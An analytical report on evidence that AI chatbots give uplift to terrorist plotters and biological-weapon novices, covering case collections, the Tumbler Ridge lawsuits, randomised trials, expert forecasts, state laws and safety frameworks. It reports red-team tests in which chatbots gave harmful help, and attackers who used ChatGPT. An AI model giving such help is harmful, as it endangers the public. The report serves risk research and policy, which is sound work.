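The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published one of these collections in October 2026. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It covers the operational use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and leaves out cases in which extremists used it only for propaganda. ICCT also writes that it has identified "at least eleven" such plots, which is consistent with twelve. Twelve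 is the better figure to use because it is the number ICCT analysed.

In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the possible planning. A case like this increases the number of AI-assisted plots but not the number of deaths.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a similar database, summarised by *Small Wars Journal*, of plots and attacks during 2025 in which people used AI for operational planning. Broekaert and Webber report a notable rise in such cases and say that people used AI to learn, to picture what they intended to do, and to refine their plans in conversation. Their database and ICCT's cover some of the same months, so adding the two totals would probably count some plots twice.

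The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremist media, has a looser list. *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (The Algemeiner, 2025) reports that the list includes attacks in the United States and Israel. It also includes a man who created an AI companion, then went to Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 intending to murder Queen Elizabeth II, but killed nobody. His case predates ChatGPT, so a collection that starts in 2025 makes the use of AI look newer than it is.

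AI may also be replacing human advisers. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says that "virtual planners" in conflict zones used to contact people on social media and urge them to attack. He says lone actors now turn to chatbots for that support to some extent. This could distort the baseline, because the definition of a lone actor used here excludes people who get practical help from a virtual planner but includes those who get the same help from a chatbot. If plotters switched from virtual planners to chatbots, lone-actor attacks would appear to increase even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

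### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented deadly case was in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives this account, which comes from the police via *The Guardian*. The shooting also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

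The safety team at OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence eight months earlier, in June 2025, but the company did not alert the police. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that members of the team recommended contacting the police and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled the team. The lawsuit bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*.

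Families and survivors have sued too. In early September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed complaints in a federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The 30 new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

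OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection under the US First Amendment as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The company also wanted to keep the chat records sealed, but in early December a judge ordered their release with most of the redactions removed (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*; The News International).

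These lawsuits are mainly about OpenAI's failure to warn the police, which is separate from uplift. If a warning would have led the police to stop the attacker, OpenAI could have prevented eight deaths even if ChatGPT gave her no help. To work out how many deaths ChatGPT added, we would need to know whether she would have attacked without it and, if so, how many people she would have killed. The records might show whether she had decided to attack before she discussed violence with the chatbot, but they can't show what she would have done if it had not existed.

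### How the death tolls compare

Eight deaths is a high toll for a lone attacker. The average is usually about 0.5 to 1 death per attack, and even the deadly attacks in Cengiz and Karademir's data killed 3.6 people on average. But such tolls were not rare among public mass shootings before ChatGPT was released. Lankford and Silver's figures imply that about 18 shootings in the United States killed at least eight people between 2010 and August 2019. START would also count the killings at the home and the school as separate incidents, and the six deaths at the school are close to the median of five for American public shootings that kill at least four.

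Four other attacks with a reported link to AI had very different outcomes:

| Attack | Victims killed | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, US, 1 January 2025 | 14 | MEMRI includes it in its list |
| Las Vegas, US, 1 January 2025 | 0 | The attacker used ChatGPT while preparing |
| Israel, 5 March 2025 | 0 | The attacker consulted ChatGPT beforehand |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | 0 | The attacker wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help |
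| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 10 February 2026 | 8 | OpenAI flagged the attacker's conversations |

The five AI-assisted attacks killed an average of 4.4 people each, at least four times the baseline average. Without New Orleans the average falls to 2.0, and without Tumbler Ridge as well it falls to zero. But the share of attacks that killed anyone, two of five, is not unusual. If each attack had the baseline 28 percent chance of killing someone, there would be a 43 percent chance of at least two deadly attacks among the five.

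These five attacks are not a random sample either. Journalists and researchers examine an attack that kills 14 people much more closely than one that hurts nobody, so they are more likely to discover any use of AI in the deadlier attack. This alone could make AI-assisted attacks look deadlier than others.

The table leaves out a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the people behind it belonged to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell and had used ChatGPT for research. Before adding this attack to a baseline for small cells, an analyst would have to find out how many people took part and whether a larger organisation directed or helped them.

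Twelve plots are also too few for a reliable average. If eleven killed nobody and the twelfth killed 14 people, the average would be 1.17 deaths, slightly above the usual range. If the twelfth killed eight, the average would be 0.67, well within that range. Even if all twelve of ICCT's plots had led to attacks, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least seven had killed someone.

Terrorism as a whole did not become more deadly in the European Union as chatbots spread. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, counts 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025 and attributes most of them to lone actors or small cells. ASIS International puts the 2024 figure at 58. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that the 2025 attacks killed six people and that about half of the attacks failed or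 were foiled. That is 0.13 deaths per recorded attack, or about 0.27 per completed attack. These low figures are evidence against AI having had a large, immediate effect in Europe, but not against a small one.

We also can't divide the AI-assisted cases by Europol's total to find how common they are. The attacker in Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old who injured three fellow students, gave no political motive. Reports on extremists' use of AI include his attack, but ASIS International's breakdown of Europol's 45 attacks by country lists none in Finland. The calculation would therefore count his attack among the AI-assisted cases but not in the total.

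### Why use doesn't show an effect

More than a billion people use AI, about one in eight worldwide, so some attackers would use it even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Plotters may be more likely than the general population to use chatbots, because many plotters are young. Cook reports that around a third of the people arrested on suspicion of terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18.

As chatbots spread, the number of plots counted as AI-assisted will also rise, whether or not AI helps the plotters. Suppose there are 40 plots a year, and the share of plotters who use a chatbot rises from one in ten to one in two. The number of AI-assisted plots would rise from four a year to 20, while the total stayed at 40. Dass told DW that many more attacks will probably involve AI in some way, but he doubts that AI alone will make attacks succeed or greatly increase their number.

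Investigators have probably reported only a small part of plotters' AI use so far. START's totals work out to nearly 1,000 incidents of terrorism and targeted violence a year in the United States. At that rate, ICCT's twelve plots in 22 months equal less than 1 percent of the American incidents, even though ICCT also searched Canada and Europe. The comparison is rough because START includes attacks without a political motive, but if only a tenth of the American incidents were extremist plots, twelve would still equal less than 7 percent of them. Unless plotters use chatbots less than other people do, most of their use has gone unreported. The number of reported cases could then multiply as police begin to look for chatbot records routinely, much as START's new software helped to raise the number of recorded attacks in 2012.

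The public cases are a biased sample. Security agencies often don't release details of how someone used AI, according to DW, though an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include chat logs. Court filings contain more about people who stand trial than about attackers who die, as more than a third did in Cengiz and Karademir's data. The Tumbler Ridge attacker died, and an order to publish her conversations came only through lawsuits against OpenAI.

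Prosecutors also have more reason to quote the messages that best show intent than a chatbot's refusals, its mistakes, or answers that gave the suspect no new information. Some messages that look bad in court have little to do with capability. The man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities, according to DW. Those images may be evidence of his state of mind, but they would not have helped anyone start a fire.

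The hardest problem is still that nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without AI. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, sees no clear evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists, but says it can speed someone towards violence by confirming their grievances. Adam Hadley, who directs the British organisation Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argues that chatbots make the search faster and easier, so people with little time or ability can get further.

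Hadley's argument could be right about some plotters and wrong about others. Saving a week makes little difference to someone who would have carried on anyway, but it could be decisive for someone who would otherwise have lost interest.

### What tests of chatbots measure

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) found that chatbots sometimes give harmful help. Tech Against Terrorism found the same, as reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Such tests measure whether a model will answer, not how many deaths its answers would add.

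GAO notes that the information its testers received already existed, although the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. The testers also stopped once they had a plan, while a real plotter would still have to do the physical work and might have second thoughts.

A pass-or-fail result is even less informative, because it depends on where the testers set the threshold. Tech Against Terrorism fails a model for a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or for an overall score below 90 out of 100. Three in five of the more than 130 models it tested failed. If a model had a 1 percent chance of answering each of 100 such requests, it would have a 63 percent chance of answering at least one and therefore failing. A strict standard is sensible for a company deciding whether its safeguards need work, but the 60 percent failure rate is not the chance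 that a plotter will get useful help.

### Data that would separate use from effect

Researchers need to study plots both with and without AI. Police would have to check every case for chatbot use in the same way, and record when they found none. Researchers could then compare how many plotters in each group obtained what they needed, how many attempted an attack and how many killed someone.

Researchers would need far more cases than any collection has now to reliably detect a modest effect of AI. If AI raised the share of attacks that kill someone from 28 to 35 percent, they would need about 690 attacks with AI and 690 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. If AI doubled the share to 56 percent, about 45 of each would be enough. A very large effect could become visible fairly soon if police collected the data consistently.

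Even a clear difference in success rates between plotters who use AI and those who don't could be misleading. The least capable plotters might rely most on chatbots, and so fail more often than others even though AI helps them. Or AI users might succeed more often because the most committed plotters do more research of every kind, even if AI makes no difference. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to compare people who had similar training, money and commitment before they turned to AI.

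Complete, dated chat histories would also help, particularly alongside the plotter's search history. Researchers could use them to check whether the plan existed before the conversations, whether the plotter had already found the same information elsewhere, and whether they acted on the answer. The evidence of uplift would be better if a plotter had been stuck for months and got past the problem the day after asking a chatbot than if they had already solved it before asking. Researchers could also record which bottleneck each conversation concerned and whether the plotter then failed at a different one.

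Researchers could also check whether plotters who used a company's chatbot after the company tightened its safeguards made less progress than those who used it before. Deaths are too rare to measure this, so researchers would have to look at earlier stages of plots. The comparison would fail if plotters moved to another company's model.

Researchers can also interview attackers. According to ICCT, members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that the group uses AI a lot. Boko Haram is a large organisation, but researchers could ask convicted lone plotters too what they had tried before using a chatbot and what they would have done without one. Some would exaggerate or misremember, so researchers would need to check their answers against the chat logs.

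### Chat records as warnings

A plotter who asks a chatbot for help also creates a record that the police can use. If a company notices the conversations before an attack, it can warn the police, and investigators can later use the chat records to establish intent or find accomplices. If these records lead to the discovery of plots that would otherwise have stayed secret, AI-assisted plots will appear to fail unusually often in the collections, partly because the police read the plotters' messages.

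Deciding whom to report is difficult because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a billion users include 300 people who will attack alone this year. A system that flags 90 percent of them, and one in 100,000 of everyone else, would flag 270 attackers and about 10,000 other people, so only about one in 38 of those flagged would be an attacker. Staff can shorten the list by reading the conversations, but some cases will remain doubtful. Reporting all of these would send the police to many harmless people, and a company that waits for certainty will miss some attackers.

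If enough of the warnings are right, they could outweigh modest uplift. Suppose chatbots made attacks by lone actors 20 percent deadlier, but chat records also let the police stop one in five attacks that would otherwise have happened. Deaths would fall by 4 percent. If the police stopped only one in ten, deaths would rise by 8 percent.

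## Judging a claim of uplift by trials and legal thresholds

A controlled trial can show what similar people do with and without AI. Researchers recruit volunteers, decide at random who may use AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Police records don't allow this comparison because they can't show what a plotter would have done without AI.

### How a controlled trial works

Real plotters decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, which is the main weakness of comparing those who do with those who don't. Random assignment removes this weakness because the two groups then differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

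The comparison group needs ordinary internet access. Otherwise the trial would credit AI with everything a search engine can do.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to prepare an attack, so they give them a harmless task that requires similar skills. They often report the result as a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes 1, the researchers can't rule out that AI had no effect.

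The difficulty of the stand-in task also matters. AI can't raise the success rate much if nearly everyone can do the task unaided, and if hardly anyone can do it even with AI, there will be too few successes to detect a real effect.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had the second of these problems. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. After four hours of training in using AI, they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete the tasks. The models ran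 without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
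| Completed the core tasks | 4 | 5 |
| Success rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not significant. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

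The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was on one of the core tasks, which 69 percent of the AI group completed, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 percent and 63 percent, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way, and four independent tests have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

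AI users also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody reaches a late step without completing the earlier ones, so a lead on one early step can carry over to the steps after it.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86 percent probability that it helped at all. For these people, tasks and models, AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

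### What stronger models change

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and some of the obstacles they describe have probably shrunk. For example, the models often gave wrong answers on one core task. AI users requested their supplies sooner than other participants but were no more likely to request the right ones. A more accurate model should help more with this task.

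Other obstacles had less to do with what the models knew. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Heavier use of AI did not predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked. They think novices may need more practice with AI, or better interfaces, to benefit fully from it.

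Participants' impressions were also a poor guide to how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Convicted plotters would probably make similar errors if researchers asked them how much a chatbot had helped.

The trial is good evidence about the models available in the middle of 2025. Anyone who cites it to show that current models don't help novices has to explain why a year of progress made no difference.

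### Larger gains on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems that required only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts attempted four of the eight problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

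The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Zhang and colleagues assigned 47 participants at random, but the other ten, who answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternated between working with and without AI. Alternation lets each person serve as their own comparison, but ten is a small sample, and participants could carry what they learned from one task to the next. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

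The ratio of 4.16 also leaves out the baseline success rate. It could describe a rise from 5 to 21 percent, which would mean that most novices still can't do the work with AI, or a rise from 20 to 83 percent, which would mean that most can.

The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so the novices were failing to get, or failing to trust, the models' best answers. Novices could do better with the same models as people learn to use AI better, or as agents take over more of the task.

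Older studies of written work found much smaller gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, access to AI made no significant difference to experts' ratings of how workable the attack plans were. The rise from almost no gain to a fourfold one is consistent with the models having improved, but the tasks also differed.

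Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, just below the 2.63 where Zhang and colleagues' interval for accuracy on questions starts. The laboratory interval is lower, as we would expect if execution limited past attackers more than knowledge did, but this is weak evidence because the two studies measured different things.

### From a trial result to a death toll

These trials measure only part of the success rate, which is one of the three factors that make up expected harm. Hong and colleagues tested the skills bottleneck but removed most of the others by supplying the laboratory and materials, paying the participants and giving them no reason to fear arrest. No trial of this kind can show whether AI makes people more willing to attack, or how many people an attack would kill.

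Suppose 100 people attempt a difficult attack over ten years. Without AI, 5 percent of them manage the technical work, and 1 percent of those complete everything else, so we would expect 0.05 successful attacks. If AI doubles the success rate for the technical work, we would expect 0.1. If a successful attack kills ten people, AI adds an expected half a death over the ten years, but if it kills 10,000, AI adds 500. A trial would give a risk ratio of 2 in both cases.

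Some researchers try to fill the gap by asking experts to forecast the final outcome. Williams, Righetti and colleagues did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

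| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts do a demanding laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought that two safeguards together would remove nearly all of the added risk. One is stronger protection of AI models against misuse, and the other is a legal duty on suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

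A 0.3 percent annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year, almost five times the 63 a year in Cengiz and Karademir's data on lone actors. A 1.5 percent chance means at least 1,500. But these figures cover epidemics caused by anyone, including states and large organisations, so they can't simply be added to a baseline for individuals. Righetti separately estimated a baseline risk of 0.15 percent for individuals and very small groups.

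The condition for the 1.5 percent estimate has already been met. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, which most participants had not expected any AI to do until after 2030. If the experts meant their answer literally, their estimate for 2028 should now be about five times what it was.

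But a later survey suggests that we shouldn't treat the 1.5 percent as the current risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 77 forecasters and experts answered a similar question before learning the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Their median answer was again 0.3 percent, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were not the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it does suggest that the 1.5 percent reflects how alarming the milestone sounded in advance.

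Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 to predict the trial's main result:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast of the best general forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts underestimated how soon AI would excel at a written test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. A forecast of deaths based directly on test scores could contain both errors.

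The trial changed opinion only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5 percent without it. Given that fivefold gain, the median estimate was 0.7 percent, roughly double the original 0.3 percent.

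That is a plausible relationship, because technical skill is only one bottleneck. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which better-informed novices would hardly affect. But the relationship is still a judgement about an event too rare to check against a record. Righetti helped write both the trial paper and the 2025 forecasting study, so their agreement with Righetti's own estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

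### The threshold in three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

New York adopted the same threshold when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and so did Illinois in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

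All three laws count deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet the threshold. None of the laws defines "serious injury" in its list of definitions, so two analysts could agree on the facts of an attack and still disagree about whether it met the threshold.

The legal test covers the model's role as well as the number of casualties. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot helped someone plan a conventional attack that killed 100 people, the attack would normally fall outside all three. The laws therefore cover some rare, very deadly events but leave out the attacks that lone actors usually carry out. A model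 could add deaths every year and still be found to pose no catastrophic risk in this legal sense.

The laws also include a version of the baseline, because they exclude risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form in a source "other than a foundation model", the broad kind of AI model behind modern chatbots. Lawmakers thus avoided comparing each new model with the last one. But the exclusion covers only information, and a chatbot can also explain, correct and encourage. It is easier to establish whether a fact is public than whether a novice could have found, understood and used it, which is what a trial tests.

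The phrase "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic in a given year. A company could call an increase of 0.1 percentage points in that chance immaterial, while a regulator could point out that it means at least 100 more expected deaths a year.

Under the reporting rules, developers must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, if anyone is hurt. For misuse, they must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. It is unclear whether the misuse rule covers an attacker who received expert-level help and then failed, although analysts could learn the most from such cases about which bottlenecks AI has eased and which remain.

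### Which past attacks would reach it

All six attacks in the earlier table of the deadliest cases killed more than 50 people, so they would pass the casualty test on deaths alone. None would meet the rest of the definition, since no frontier model existed at the time. For other attacks, the result can depend on the injured:

| Attack | Victims killed | Serious injuries needed to pass 50 |
|---|---|---|
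| Norway, 2011 | 77 | None |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | 60 | None |
| Orlando, 2016 | 49 | 2 |
| Port Arthur, 1996 | 35 | 16 |
| Bondi Beach, 2025 | 15 | 36 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | 14 | 37 |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | 8 | 43 |

The attack in Tumbler Ridge, the best-documented deadly attack by a ChatGPT user, injured 27 people. Even if every injury were serious, the attack would fall well below these laws' threshold.

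The power law applied to lone actors earlier implies about two attacks with more than 50 deaths in 15 years, or about one every eight years. That fits the two that occurred, in Norway and Nice. Attacks that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people would be more frequent, but nobody has fitted a curve to deaths and serious injuries combined.

An earlier draft of SB 53, as described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Counting only deaths, that would exclude the attacks in Norway, Las Vegas and Nice and leave only five of the attacks discussed here. The curve implies that lone actors would kill more than 100 people about once in 20 years, so attacks above the final threshold of 50 should be about two and a half times as common as those above 100.

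The forecasting surveys cover only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, 2,000 times the death threshold in the laws. An attack that killed 500 would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not count in the surveys, so the 0.3 percent is not the chance of crossing the legal threshold.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The state laws leave much of the detail to the developers. A large developer must publish, and comply with, a framework that explains which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it tests for them. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for each later one.

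Such a duty is only as strict as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' 2025 frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By that standard, a good framework states how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on this point. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

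We can't check past attacks against a threshold like that, as the table above does for the laws, because nobody can say whether the Norway attack was "severe" enough or how much help with it would have been too much. Several companies also judged risk partly by comparison with their competitors, which brings back the moving baseline that the state laws avoid.

A company could instead promise, for instance, that its models will add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. Outsiders could compare that with the baseline for lone actors, which is roughly 12 percent a year. They could still dispute the company's estimate, but they would know what it had promised. Critics could fairly object that the estimate would be so uncertain that the promise would give false comfort, but a vague threshold hides the same uncertainty instead of reducing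 it.

### A checklist for uplift claims

A reader can ask five questions about a claim of uplift. The table applies them to the judgement in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) that uplift exists but "primarily affects digital rather than physical tasks".

| Question | What a good answer includes | Answer for this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which actor? | Training, resources and number of people | Mainly novices, many of them students |
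| Compared with what? | The same kind of people without AI | People using the internet without AI |
| Which factor? | Attempt rate, success rate or severity | Part of the success rate |
| How large? | Success rates, a ratio and an interval | About 4.2 times on computer tasks (2.63–6.87) and 1.4 times in a laboratory (0.74–2.62) |
| On what evidence? | The type of study and the models tested | Mostly trials, with models from mid-2025 or earlier |

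The judgement includes a good comparison, which many claims lack. Its digital half is also well supported, since the whole interval lies above 1. The physical half is less well supported because it depends heavily on one trial, which had nine successes on its main measure and could easily have missed a doubling.

The age of the evidence is a bigger problem, because the models in both trials were at least a year old by September 2026. The judgement is acceptable as a description of what AI did for novices in 2025, but not as a limit on what current models can do for them. It offers little evidence either way about people with some training, insiders and small cells. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, and measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure one by one.

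Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. "A randomised trial found that AI doesn't help novices make biological weapons" specifies an actor and a type of study, but it is weaker than it sounds. The trial used a stand-in task, its uncertainty interval allowed for a success rate 2.6 times as high with AI as without it, and the models it tested are out of date. Alarming claims more often rely on the wrong factor, especially if they are based on compliance tests, which measure none of the three factors.
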